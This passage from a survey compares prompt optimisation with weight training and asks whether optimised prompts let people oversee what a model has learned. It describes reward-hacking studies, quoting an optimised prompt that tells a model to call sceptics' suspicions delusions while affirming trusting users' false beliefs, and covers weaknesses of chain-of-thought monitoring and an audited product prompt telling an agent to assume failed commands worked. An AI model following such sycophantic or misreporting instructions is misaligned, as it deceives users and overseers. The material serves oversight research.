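A prompt can only steer the model that reads it. The shop's refund rule fits in one sentence, but suppose many customers wrote in a dialect that the model understood poorly. No short instruction would teach it the dialect, while training on thousands of messages might. Zhang and colleagues call knowledge that people can put into words declarative, and changes in behaviour that can't be fully verbalised procedural. They describe the procedural part as the gap

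D( p(· | θ, s_new) ‖ p(· | θ′, s_old) ),

where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after training, s_old is the prompt used in training, and s_new is the best new prompt anyone can find for the old weights. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ. They expect some gap to remain however good the new prompt is, but they offer this as an intuition and did not measure it.

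Weights also have room for far more small adjustments. A 1,000-token prompt, with each token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000, can hold at most about 17,000 bits, or 2 kilobytes. A rank-16 LoRA for Qwen3 8B contains roughly 44 million numbers. This comparison understates what a prompt can do, because a few words can draw on knowledge already in the weights. But if a skill depends on many slight changes to how the model weighs evidence, there may be no prompt that produces it.

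A longer prompt doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for command-line tasks grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and to 195 after another. Much of the new text was a list of lessons named after individual tasks. The paper also found that lessons from some tasks hurt performance on others (negative transfer). Even when every line is correct, the model has to process the whole prompt for each request, whereas a lesson stored in the weights adds no text to process.

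Rewritten prompts also help only if the task model follows them. In one experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, a version of Qwen3 8B that was relatively weak at following instructions improved from 20.0% to 47.2% on mathematics. Almost all of that gain came from changes to the weights, even though GEPA was rewriting the prompts throughout.

### What text does better

Rewriting the prompt works well when the model could follow a convention but doesn't know about it. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to put only the final answer in a box after its reasoning, and to use exact values instead of decimals. Answers that had been near-misses then matched the expected ones exactly, and the average output fell from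 1,104 tokens to 727. A prompt written by hand raised accuracy by 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

A prompt optimised for one model can also improve another. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts that GEPA optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini. The Qwen3 8B prompts also scored higher than those that MIPROv2, TextGrad and Trace had optimised directly on GPT-4.1 Mini.

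About half of this nine-point gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose by 27.7 points. On HoVer, the borrowed prompts scored 54.7, compared with 51.7 for GPT-4.1 Mini's own GEPA prompts. They added only 3.3 points on AIME-2025 and 1.1 on LiveBench-Math. This may be because the search prompts describe how the search system works, which doesn't depend on the model, while advice about mathematics depends more on each model's weaknesses. Prompts don't always transfer, as the chess experiments showed, but a LoRA for Qwen3 8B can't run on GPT-4.1 Mini at all, because its tables only fit the model they were trained with.

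Developers can undo a change to a prompt by restoring the old version, and they can do the same with weights if they saved a copy. With a prompt, they can also undo one lesson and keep the rest. If the shop stops giving refunds for opened kettles, an employee can change one line. The weights have no such line, so the shop would have to train the model again and check that nothing else had changed.

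Text is also easier to combine than weights, as in GEPA's merge step. An employee can copy a rule from one file to another, although the result still needs testing.

### Evolving prompts during reinforcement learning

E-SPL, which Zhang and colleagues first released in February 2026, uses the same rollouts to train the weights and to improve the prompts. Each round has six steps:

1. Choose three system prompts from a growing population and a batch of ten problems.
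2. Have the model answer each problem five times with each prompt, for 150 rollouts in all.
3. Update the weights. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average for the same problem and prompt, so an answer gets no credit just for having a better prompt.
4. Rank the three prompts and update their ratings.
5. Revise the best prompt. A fixed copy of the original model compares successful and failed answers to the same problem, proposes at most two edits per problem, and combines the proposals into one revision.
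6. In about one round in five, also create a prompt that combines the strengths of several others.

E-SPL needs the ratings in step 4 because the weights keep changing. A prompt that scores 60% in round 50 may be worse than one that scored 55% in round 10, when the model was weaker. E-SPL therefore uses only the ranking within each round and feeds it into TrueSkill, a system for rating players in games. TrueSkill gives each prompt an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ, and E-SPL favours prompts with a high μ + 2σ. A prompt rated 27 with an uncertainty of 5 gets 37, ahead of one rated 30 with an uncertainty of 2, which gets 34. Like ProTeGi's selection rule, this gives new prompts a chance to be selected while their ratings are still uncertain.

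E-SPL scored highest on all four tests. It used three times as many rollouts as ordinary GRPO, but this doesn't fully explain its lead. When Zhang and colleagues gave GRPO the same number, it reached only 50.5% on HMMT and 39.2% on BeyondAIME. E-SPL's gain is best supported on BeyondAIME, where three runs averaged 44.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4. Evolving the prompts first and training the weights afterwards scored 58.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 60.6% for doing both together. In the combined version, the optimiser always reads the current model's mistakes. E-SPL added about 20% to the time per round.

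People can read and correct the prompts that E-SPL produces, and some need correcting. One principle was to pair certain points of a network "along efficient paths", which is too vague to guarantee the shortest total distance. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the exact procedure. But E-SPL also trains the weights on thousands of answers written under such principles, so correcting a principle may not remove habits that the model formed while following the old one.

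### Fast-Slow Training

Fast-Slow Training, the method in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, alternates between rewriting prompts and training weights. GEPA first rewrites the prompts for the current model and keeps four to eight that do well on different problems. Reinforcement learning then trains the weights for six steps with these prompts, and the cycle repeats. *P^2O* (2026) also combines GEPA with weight training, but runs GEPA only on hard examples.

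On three tasks, Fast-Slow Training reached reinforcement learning's best score in 1.4 to 3 times fewer steps. Tiwari and colleagues also fitted curves to estimate where each method's accuracy would level off. They estimated 47.4% for Fast-Slow Training against 43.0% for reinforcement learning on predicting the output of code, 49.2% against 46.4% on mathematics, and 25.0% against 17.3% on a hard version of HoVer. These estimates are partly extrapolations beyond the end of training.

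Fast-Slow Training also changed the weights less. At the same score, the trained model's KL divergence from the original was up to 70% lower than with reinforcement learning alone, which seems to leave it more able to learn something new. When a model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning was then trained on the hard HoVer task, its score fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. A model trained on mathematics with Fast-Slow Training learned HoVer almost as well as the original model did.

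Tiwari and colleagues then tested how much of the learning was in the prompt by running all four combinations of original or trained weights with original or evolved prompts. On the hard HoVer task, the evolved prompts alone scored 10.6%, the trained weights alone 11.6%, and the two together 21.2%. Someone who read only the prompts would miss a large part of what the system had learned on HoVer and nearly all of what it had learned on mathematics. Researchers could use the same test on other hybrids to estimate how much of the learning is in the prompt.

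### Distilling a prompt into the weights

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. To distil a prompt, developers collect a model's answers with the prompt and train a model to give similar answers without it. The trained model then does not have to process the prompt each time.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Meets Reinforcement Learning for Global and Local Interpretability*, do this with a rulebook for classifying text. Their method, EXTC, has three stages:

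1. Learn the rulebook. A large model adds exceptions to rules that gave wrong labels and writes new rules for cases that none covered. A search then selects a small set that works well on validation data.
2. Distil it. With the rulebook in its prompt, a large "teacher" model writes up to four explanations and labels for each training text. EXTC keeps the first one with the correct label and trains a model with 4 billion weights to produce the explanation and label from the text alone.
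3. Go beyond it. GRPO trains the small model further, skipping texts for which all its answers are right or all are wrong.

One task was to predict from a discharge summary whether a patient would return to hospital. The average F1 score was 0.517 with step-by-step reasoning, 0.597 with the rulebook, 0.620 after distillation and 0.652 after reinforcement learning. More than half of the total gain therefore came before distillation, but the later stages also switch to a smaller model, so the scores don't fully isolate the effect of each stage.

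The finished classifier no longer reads the rulebook, so if a doctor deletes a bad rule, the classifier's predictions stay the same until somebody generates new explanations and retrains it. The third stage also teaches it to handle cases that the teacher got wrong, and nobody adds what it learns there to the rulebook. The classifier still writes an explanation for each prediction, so people can examine individual decisions, but they no longer have a complete list of its rules.

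Distillation can also reduce accuracy somewhat. In a preliminary test by Tiwari and colleagues, simply distilling the prompts into the weights levelled off at a lower accuracy than Fast-Slow Training. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tested, a more selective approach for E-SPL. If deleting a principle no longer lowers the prompt's rating, the model may have absorbed it already, and developers could move it into the weights to keep the prompt short. Zhang and colleagues leave open which principles should stay in the prompt, where people can still inspect and correct them.

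## Can people read, check and maintain the resulting prompts?

When a lesson is written in the prompt, an employee can find the line and change it. To do this well, they have to understand the line, know why it is there and notice if it is wrong. A prompt can make one of these easy and the others hard.

People who manage the risks of AI agents distinguish legible behaviour, which people can understand, from auditable behaviour, which they can reconstruct afterwards from records. Similarly, a prompt is legible if people can understand its text, and auditable if there is a record of which examples and feedback led to each line. Suppose the shop's prompt says "If the customer is angry, answer refund". Anyone can read that sentence, but without a record nobody can tell whether it came from fifty messages or from one. Even with a record, a reviewer who has never dealt with angry questions about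 late parcels may see nothing wrong with it.

### Why some searches produce nonsense

Some optimisers choose a prompt's tokens directly instead of having a language model write the prompt. AutoPrompt (2020) swaps tokens one at a time, using the task model's gradients to find promising replacements. RLPrompt (2022) trains a small network to pick tokens that lead to high scores. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) describes RLPrompt's prompts as ungrammatical but effective.

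The clearest demonstration comes from Melamed and McCabe (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, who replaced readable prompts with unintelligible strings that made a model behave in much the same way. The search samples answers y₁ to yₙ from the model with the original prompt. It then looks for a string c that makes those answers as probable as possible:

c* = arg max over c of [ log P(y₁ | c) + … + log P(yₙ | c) ].

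With many samples, this amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the answers to the two prompts. The search replaces one token of c at a time and keeps a replacement if it improves the fit. George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models* gives an example for the question "What are the risks of AI?" The twin is a jumble of Latin and Cyrillic fragments, including "problem" and "vil caused", and both prompts lead the model to begin "Sure, here are some issues with AI". The twins also work on other models.

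The formula has no term for grammar. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁵¹ strings of ten tokens. Only a tiny share are sentences, so the best-fitting string is unlikely to be one.

An optimiser model searches a much smaller space because it proposes only text to which it assigns a high probability. If it gave each token in a particular ten-token nonsense string a probability of 1 in 10,000, it would write that string with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, so in practice the metric would never score it. Prompts from GEPA, TextGrad and similar methods are therefore readable because of how the optimiser writes, not because the metric rewards clear prose. RLPrompt lacks this protection against nonsense because it trains its token picker directly on the scores.

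People may be able to trace an effect to part of a prompt even when they cannot read the whole. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied machine-generated prompts for six models. The last token was often intelligible and strongly affected the output, and human experts could reliably pick out the most influential tokens afterwards. According to George Washington University's description of a 2025 follow-up, such prompts consist mostly of punctuation and rarer nouns, and a simple classifier could recognise them from a small part of the model's internal activity.

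Sometimes people can read a prompt but can't explain why it works. A maintainer who wanted to improve on Promptbreeder's one-word prompt, "SOLUTION", would have little idea what to try next.

### Prompt hygiene

A readable prompt can still be long, repetitive and hard to maintain. Singhal and colleagues at the company Distyl AI use the term "prompt hygiene" for the qualities that make a prompt practical to use and maintain. They measured it while promoting their own optimiser, PrefPO. In each round of PrefPO, a model compares the outputs of two prompts, picks the better set and explains its choice. The optimiser then rewrites the losing prompt using that explanation.

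The main hygiene test used 148 writing tasks with exact requirements, such as a minimum number of sentences or a fixed last line. PrefPO and TextGrad each optimised a separate prompt for every task. A variant called PrefPO-Minimal also told the optimiser to make minimal changes. GPT-4.1 rated the prompts from 0 to 2 on each of three qualities:

- Readability is how easily a person understands the prompt on first reading.
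- Specification quality is whether the prompt describes the desired output without trying to control every detail of how the model produces it.
- Maintainability is how easily a person could find and fix the instruction responsible for a bad output.

| Prompts | Length compared with original | Added repetition (percentage points) | Rating out of 6 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
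| Original | 1.0 | 0 | 5.50 | 0 |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 2.2 | 1.2 | 5.26 | 75.7 |
| PrefPO | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.16 | 82.4 |
| TextGrad | 14.7 | 11.7 | 2.76 | 84.5 |

The original prompts pass no tasks in the last column because Singhal and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. TextGrad's figure of 14.7 is an average with a standard deviation of 10.8, so some of its prompts were longer. The average also covers every prompt TextGrad produced along the way, including ones a developer would never use.

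One of TextGrad's prompts shows how this growth happens. The task was to write a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop and end it with "Is there anything else I can help with?" TextGrad's prompt has 4,002 characters and PrefPO's has 350, and both passed every run. TextGrad's repeats the rule about the last line many times in different words. It also bans apostrophes, quotation marks and accented letters from the whole poem, and tells the model to check its output as if it were running a computer program. A person can understand nearly every line, but if a shop used a prompt like this and its replies came out stiff and without contractions, an employee would have to search several overlapping lists to find out why.

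Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO's prompts grow less because each round revises only the losing prompt, so changes have fewer chances to accumulate, but they did not test this. The results for PrefPO-Minimal show that asking for small edits affects how much prompts grow, though it may have reduced accuracy. The 6.7-point accuracy gap between the two versions is about the margin of error on each score.

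Hygiene and accuracy did not conflict much elsewhere. On nine reasoning tasks, PrefPO averaged 87.5%, MIPROv2 87.3%, GEPA 87.0% and TextGrad 85.0%. Some of TextGrad's prompts reached about 10,000 characters. In MIPROv2's prompts, 34% of the text was repetitive, compared with 1.4% in PrefPO's. The repetition measure counts recurring three-word sequences, and MIPROv2 puts up to eight worked examples in a prompt. Examples in the same format repeat phrases, but this is less of a problem for a maintainer than one rule stated in four ways, because somebody who changes one copy of the rule can easily miss the others.

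### What did human raters think?

Singhal and colleagues had sixteen researchers and engineers rate a small sample of the prompts without knowing which method had produced them. The sample covered ten tasks, and each method's prompt for a task received three ratings. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.53 out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.60. PrefPO's prompts scored higher on readability (1.43 against 1.10), specification quality (0.93 against 0.70) and maintainability (1.17 against 0.80).

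These ratings support the model's verdict only weakly. All 16 raters worked at Distyl AI and used the same rubric as the model. They agreed little with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17 (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is agreement by chance). GPT-4.1's ratings put PrefPO 2.4 points ahead on all 148 tasks but only 1.0 point ahead on these ten, close to the human difference of 0.9. The ten tasks were chosen to cover the whole range of GPT-4.1's ratings, so they included more of PrefPO's weaker prompts than a random sample would.

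### Optimisers can also shorten prompts

Optimised prompts can be shorter than the alternatives. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA's prompts, which have no separate set of worked examples, were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's. But GEPA's prompts can also grow a lot, as its prompt for command-line tasks did.

An optimised prompt can be shorter than a hand-written one. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spotify system that writes short profiles of people's listening habits, which feed into recommendations for millions of users. The team wrote seven versions of the prompt by hand, then used MIPROv2 and another optimiser from the DSPy library to build a prompt of about 2,000 tokens, a third of the length of the best hand-written one. It scored 80.2% on an average of several quality measures. The longest hand-written prompt had produced the most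 factual and coherent profiles, while a shorter one had produced the most specific.

The starting point probably explains much of the difference between this result and TextGrad's. An optimiser that begins with one sentence has to add text to explain the task, whereas one measured against thousands of tokens of instructions, which people had edited over several rounds, can find a shorter way to do the same job.

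Fazelnia and colleagues also shortened the prompt with LLMLingua, a program that deletes the tokens carrying the least information. Cutting about 6,800 tokens to 3,428 barely changed the profiles' factuality rating, from 8.66 to 8.61 out of 10. At 1,803 tokens, the rating fell to 7.80 and only 73.1% of the outputs had the required structure. At 1,202 tokens, the rating was 3.31 and only 16.5% had that structure. The optimised prompt was nearly as short as the second of these. Rewriting also helps human maintainers because it leaves whole sentences, whereas deleting individual tokens can break them up.

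### How do people keep track of changes to prompts?

Software developers save each set of changes as a "commit", with a short message that should say what they changed and why. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Only 204 of the 931 commit messages (22%) mentioned that a prompt had changed, and 142 of those said only something like "Update prompts". The other 62, about 7% of all the messages, gave some detail. Some developers may have explained their changes elsewhere, for example in a discussion page or a code comment.

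Prompts written by hand also tend to grow. Additions made up 30.1% of the changes and removals 8.8%. Some edits introduced contradictions. One developer changed the chunk size in a code-writing instruction from 400 lines to 150, but left "Generate the next 400 lines" at the end of the prompt. Another prompt contained an instruction to write chapters of "a meaningful length and not short", and a later edit added "Keep it short!"

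To find such cases, Tafreshipour and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious changes, then checked those changes by hand. They confirmed 15 of the 205 flagged, so a reviewer would have read about 14 warnings for each real contradiction. Nobody checked the changes the model hadn't flagged, so the true number of contradictions could be higher.

Testing was even more lacking than documentation. Of 101 projects examined, only seven had test cases or sample inputs that made it possible to check whether documented changes had the intended effect. Many prompts contained blanks that the program filled in from a database or a user's input, so outsiders couldn't reconstruct what the model had received.

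An automated search has an advantage here, because it already produces the information that human developers leave out. Each new prompt in GEPA has a known parent, a batch of examples, feedback on them and scores from before and after the change. If developers save all of this, they have an ancestry record. For the shop, with 100 validation messages, it might look like this:

| Version | What changed | Evidence for the change | Correct out of 100 |
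|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting prompt | None | 60 |
| 2 | "Label requests for money back as refund" | Three refund requests labelled "fault" | 74 |
| 3 | "Answer with one word" | Two answers in full sentences | 78 |
| 4 | "If the customer is angry, answer refund" | One angry customer who wanted a refund | 79 |

Someone who read only version 4 would find four clear instructions, but would not learn that the last rule is based on a single message and gained one correct answer in 100, which could easily be chance. An employee who learned this from the record could look for angry messages about other matters and test the rule on those.

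Records also let people trace a false instruction to its source. Melcer and colleagues used them to find where the false claim about logic puzzles came from, which they could not have done from the finished prompt alone. But even with a full record, a model's stated reason for an edit may not be the reason the score rose, especially if the same rewrite changed several other lines.

### Testing old versions and single lines

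A version history lets people find the change that caused a fault without reading everything. Suppose the shop's prompt has gone through 32 changes and now mislabels angry questions about deliveries, which the original version got right. An employee can test the version after change 16. If it has the fault, one of the first 16 changes is responsible; otherwise, one of the last 16 is. Each test halves the number of possible changes, so five tests identify the right one. This works if the fault appears reliably and persists in every later version. It works badly for a small drop in average accuracy, because noise can make a good version look bad.

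The version history has to include the model as well as the prompt, because restoring an old prompt may not restore the old behaviour if the model has changed. Fazelnia and colleagues give the model and the prompt a single version number and test the pair before release. They also wrote roughly 50 difficult test cases, such as a listener whose request contradicts their own habits or a note that tries to give the model new instructions. By running such cases after an edit, a maintainer can check whether it has broken something that the average score doesn't cover.

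Testing a prompt by removing one line at a time also works when the prompt is continuous text, but as with rule sets, it gives misleading results when lines overlap. In a prompt like TextGrad's coffee-shop example, a maintainer would have to group the lines that repeat the same instruction and test each group by removing all of its lines at once.

The test also doesn't distinguish a good instruction from a bad one that raises the score. Someone who relied only on Melcer and colleagues' removal test would have kept the section with the false claim and deleted the other seven. Only a person who knows the subject would object that the claim is false.

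### An audit of 88 products

The largest audit of this kind, *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), covers the system prompts of 88 commercial products, including chatbots, coding assistants and agents. Lin, Zhu and colleagues took the prompts from public collections of leaked or disclosed prompts, and describe them as instructions from developers, not as the output of optimisers. The audit therefore shows what careful reviewers can find in long, readable prompts, but not whether optimised prompts are better or worse.

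The auditors examined each prompt almost sentence by sentence. They labelled an instruction as protective if it served users' interests and problematic if it worked against them, on eight matters such as honesty, privacy and respect for the user's choices. The audit had three rounds:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed passages and labels. Its instructions were to include anything that might be relevant.
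2. Six trained annotators accepted or rejected the proposals and added passages that the model had missed.
3. Three experts settled the final labels. A passage counted as problematic only if all three agreed.

The result was 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones. Problematic instructions were rare but widespread, appearing in 34 of the 88 products (38.6%). All but one of the 88 products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 covered all eight matters. One problematic instruction told an agent to assume a command had worked and carry on if it did not see the expected result. That instruction is easy to read, and a busy developer might find it sensible because it stops the agent from getting stuck.

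Requiring all three experts to agree reduces false accusations but probably leaves out some real problems. The experts set aside another 29 passages as borderline. One was an instruction for a chatbot never to suggest ending a conversation, which could be friendly or manipulative depending on the user.

An AISPA audit would also skip the shop's refund rule. Lin and colleagues exclude instructions that define a product's basic function, because these are design decisions, not questions of ethics or safety. Much of what an optimiser learns is of this kind. The shop needs someone who knows its refund policy to check whether the rule is right.

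In the audit, the products with the worst balance of protective and problematic instructions all had prompts of less than 4 kilobytes, mainly because these prompts contained few protective instructions. Reviewers therefore have to look for missing instructions as well as problematic ones, and a low repetition score does not help them find what is missing.

Long prompts take more work, however. Between 2024 and 2025, the average system prompt in the collection grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000. That is roughly 5,000 words, which would take one person about 20 minutes to read without checking anything. If an optimiser produced a new version every hour, a small team would quickly fall behind in reviewing them unless it read only the changes.

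### Can reviewers find the faults?

None of these studies measured how often people find faults in optimised prompts. Singhal and colleagues' raters spent only a few minutes on each prompt and judged how easy it would be to fix, without having to fix any. A separate model judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's as gaming their criteria, but no human raters checked those verdicts. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested people on machine-generated prompts, but asked them which tokens mattered, not whether anything was wrong.

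AISPA comes closer, since its reviewers searched for real problems. Before starting, its six annotators labelled the same 20 passages and reached an agreement score of 0.933, which shows that they applied the categories consistently to the passages they were given. The number of problems they overlooked is unknown, because nobody had a complete list to compare with.

Researchers could test how well people inspect optimised prompts by taking, say, 40 of them, adding a harmful or false rule to half, and asking reviewers to find the added rules. The results would be the share of added rules that reviewers found and the number of harmless lines they flagged. Giving only some reviewers the ancestry record would show how much it helps. Repeating the experiment with 350-character and 4,000-character prompts would show whether shortening a prompt makes faults easier to find or only makes the text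 more pleasant to read.

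## Does the text reveal what the model has learned to do?

A reviewer could understand every line of a prompt and still be wrong about how the model will behave. Reading the prompt works as oversight only if its meaning closely matches its effect on the model.

One argument for reading the optimised prompt is that the model's weights are fixed. Suppose the shop's model classifies messages differently after optimisation, while its weights, tools and settings are the same as before. The new prompt must have caused the change, so an employee can read and edit whatever the optimiser added. Reinforcement learning would have made the same change through small shifts in millions of weights.

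The text can reveal what the model has learned only if the tools stay fixed as well as the weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a revision that also lets an agent open files. The main effect may be to expose an answer key, which a reader couldn't tell from the new wording alone.

Even when nothing else changes, the argument only shows that the text causes the new behaviour. A text can cause behaviour it doesn't describe, as Melamed and McCabe's nonsense strings do.

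### Imitative generalisation

The idea of storing what a machine learns as notes for people is older than GEPA. Paul Christiano proposed it in *Learning the Prior* (2020), and Beth Barnes explained it further in *Imitative Generalisation* (2021). Their concern was that a model can fit labelled examples for reasons nobody can see, then apply the same reasons to new cases that nobody can check. Imitative generalisation instead searches for notes z that people find plausible and that help people predict the labels:

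z* = arg max over z of [ log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) ].

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing the data, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that the same person gives to the correct label yᵢ after reading the notes and the input xᵢ. People then use the best notes to judge new cases, and a model learns to imitate their judgements.

Suppose one note for the shop reads "Answer refund if the customer asks for money back" and another reads "Answer refund if the message came on a Monday". An employee who finds the first note 100 times as plausible starts with log-odds of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 in its favour. Suppose she would give each correct label a probability of 90% using the first note and 95% using the Monday note. Ten messages then add only 10 × ln(0.95/0.90) ≈ 0.5 in favour of the Monday note, so she still prefers the first. A hundred messages would add 5.4, enough to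 make her prefer the Monday note.

GEPA gives the notes to the task model instead of a person, and the score doesn't depend on how plausible a person finds them. A phrase that works through a quirk of the model would not help a person, so imitative generalisation would reject it, but GEPA could keep it.

### Three tasks with a flaw in the score

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested whether optimised prompts reveal reward hacking. They built three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring, then trained models on them with reinforcement learning and optimised prompts for them with GEPA.

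| Task | What the model has to do | Flaw in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint pointing to a wrong answer | Rewards following the hint whenever there is one |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users with false or speculative beliefs | Rewards agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, but not with sceptical users |
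| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE, and criticise the result | A model grades the chain after reading the criticism, so admitting a weak link can cost points |

A calculation for the first task shows how far the flawed score can differ from true accuracy. A model that gets 80% of the questions right when it ignores the hints would have a flawed score of about 43%, with 40 points from the questions without hints and about 3 from mistakes that happen to match the hint. If it followed every hint, its flawed score would rise to 90% and its true accuracy would fall to 40%.

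### Prompts compared with written reasoning

The usual way to catch reward hacking in a trained model is to monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Biddulph and Carroll list several weaknesses of this approach. Some models answer without writing any reasoning, and a model doesn't need to write down a decision that it can make in a single step. Reviewers see the reasoning only for inputs the model has already received, so a strategy for rare inputs can stay hidden. And if reviewers find a hack in the reasoning, they have no direct way to remove it from the weights.

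Biddulph and Carroll compared prompted and trained models with a range of hacking rates. They checked whether each optimised prompt described the hack, and whether the trained models mentioned it in their reasoning. A significant majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack. On all three tasks, trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently.

The clearest example comes from Targeted Sycophancy. The optimised prompt instructs the model to search its stored memories of the user and classify them as a sceptic, who consults doctors and lawyers or cross-checks what they read, or a believer, who acts on advice without review. The model should call a sceptic's suspicion a delusion or a reaction to stress, but treat a believer's as "objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced tech". The trained models' reasoning only sometimes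 stated that they did not share a user's delusion, and very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

The tasks favour the prompts in this comparison, because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning about them. They note that hacks in programming usually show up in the reasoning because they take planning, so prompts may have a smaller advantage there.

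A reviewer can also catch a hack that few responses mention. If one response in ten mentions it, a reviewer who reads 50 independent responses has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one mention. If only one in a thousand does, the chance is about 5%. The prompt is most useful when the trained model almost never mentions its strategy, as when it treats trusting users differently.

### Sanitisation and shortening

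Sanitisation means deleting the instructions for unwanted behaviour from an optimised prompt. Biddulph and Carroll used a language model to do this. Afterwards, the hacking rate and the flawed score generally fell, and the true score rose. Optimisation had therefore also added some useful instructions, such as how to structure a response, and these remained after the deletion.

Biddulph and Carroll also developed an automatic method for shortening a prompt by removing the parts that don't contribute to the score. The table shows how the sycophancy prompt changes when they first shorten it and then sanitise it.

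| Instruction | Optimised | Shortened | Shortened and sanitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort users into sceptics and believers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tell believers that credible evidence supports them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Say there is no scientific evidence | To sceptics | To sceptics | To everyone |
| Give professional-sounding advice | "Seek therapy" or "use encryption" | The same | "Seek therapy" |
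| Use heavy bold type and no headings | Yes | No | No |

The last column is only an illustration, because the experiments did not combine the two steps, but it shows why a sanitised prompt needs a second reading. The phrase "There is no scientific evidence" was originally the reply to sceptics. Without the distinction between users, it applies to anyone with a suspicion, including someone whose suspicion is correct. A reader who checked only that the harmful lines were gone could miss this.

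Shortening the text makes a hack easier to find by removing what surrounds it. However, the flawed score determines which parts stay. If honesty doesn't raise that score, shortening may delete an instruction to be honest. The shortened text is therefore a good summary of what the score rewards but could be a poor prompt to give to customers.

### Phrases with effects they don't describe

In a few cases, the model doing the sanitising removed the main description of a hack but left phrases that still encouraged it. Biddulph and Carroll found that hacking was less frequent than before but did not disappear. They give three kinds of leftovers:

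- Sample replies can demonstrate the hack without explaining it.
- In Hinted MMLU, some hints take the form of a fake program that appears to grade the answer. The line "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" makes the model copy the program's answer more often.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tends to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

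They reply that each run of GEPA produces only one prompt, so a person can examine it closely and question anything odd. That seems realistic for the jargon, which is out of place in advice to a distressed person. The line about a logic engine is harder to catch, because many ordinary prompts begin by giving the model a role. A reviewer would have no reason to suspect it without also seeing the fake grading programs.

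People can also measure what remains after sanitisation. Let h(p) be the hacking rate with prompt p, and write p₀ for the starting prompt, p₁ for the optimised one and p₂ for the sanitised one. Then

h(p₁) = h(p₀) + [h(p₂) − h(p₀)] + [h(p₁) − h(p₂)].

Suppose the shop uses the flawed metric that rewards listing all three labels. The model lists all three for 5% of messages with the starting prompt, 80% with the optimised prompt and 15% with the sanitised one. Of the 80 percentage points, 5 occur even with the starting prompt, 10 come from phrases left in the sanitised prompt, and 65 come from the deleted instructions. An employee who only read the text would find the instructions behind the 65 points but could easily miss what causes the other 15.

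This measurement requires counting hacks, which Biddulph and Carroll could do because they designed the flaws themselves. In a real application, people may not know what to count until something in the prompt or the outputs makes them suspicious.

A one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour far more than a long addition does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* distinguishes limits on the text, such as a maximum number of new words, from limits on behaviour, such as a maximum KL divergence between the old and new outputs. Letting an optimiser change only one sentence at a time makes its edits easier to review, but doesn't limit how much they can change the model's behaviour.

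### Do models follow the meaning of a prompt?

If a model responded to a prompt for reasons unrelated to the prompt's meaning, reading the prompt would not reveal what the model had learned to do. Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick tested this possibility in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2022). They wrote more than 30 prompts for a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts described the task, while others were irrelevant or misleading. When the models learned from a few labelled examples, many of the irrelevant and misleading prompts worked as well as those that described the task.

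That result doesn't carry over directly to prompt optimisation. Most of Webson and Pavlick's models learned the task by changing their weights, so the labelled examples could teach them what the prompt left out. In prompt optimisation the weights are fixed, so the model has only the text and its earlier training. Newer models have also had much more training in following instructions.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) studied subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to another model through data that seem unrelated to it. For example, a "teacher" model with a system prompt to love cats continues sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers can also come to prefer cats, although the numbers contain no apparent reference to them.

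Hu and colleagues tried to recover the teacher's prompt from the numbers. Write s* for that prompt and s for a guess. If p(· | x, s) is the model's distribution of answers to a request x when it has prompt s, the average loss of the guess is

L(s) = constant + E[ D( p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s) ) ],

where D is the KL divergence. The divergence is zero when the guess equals the original and, under mild conditions, only then. A perfect search would therefore find the original prompt, but there are far too many possible texts to try.

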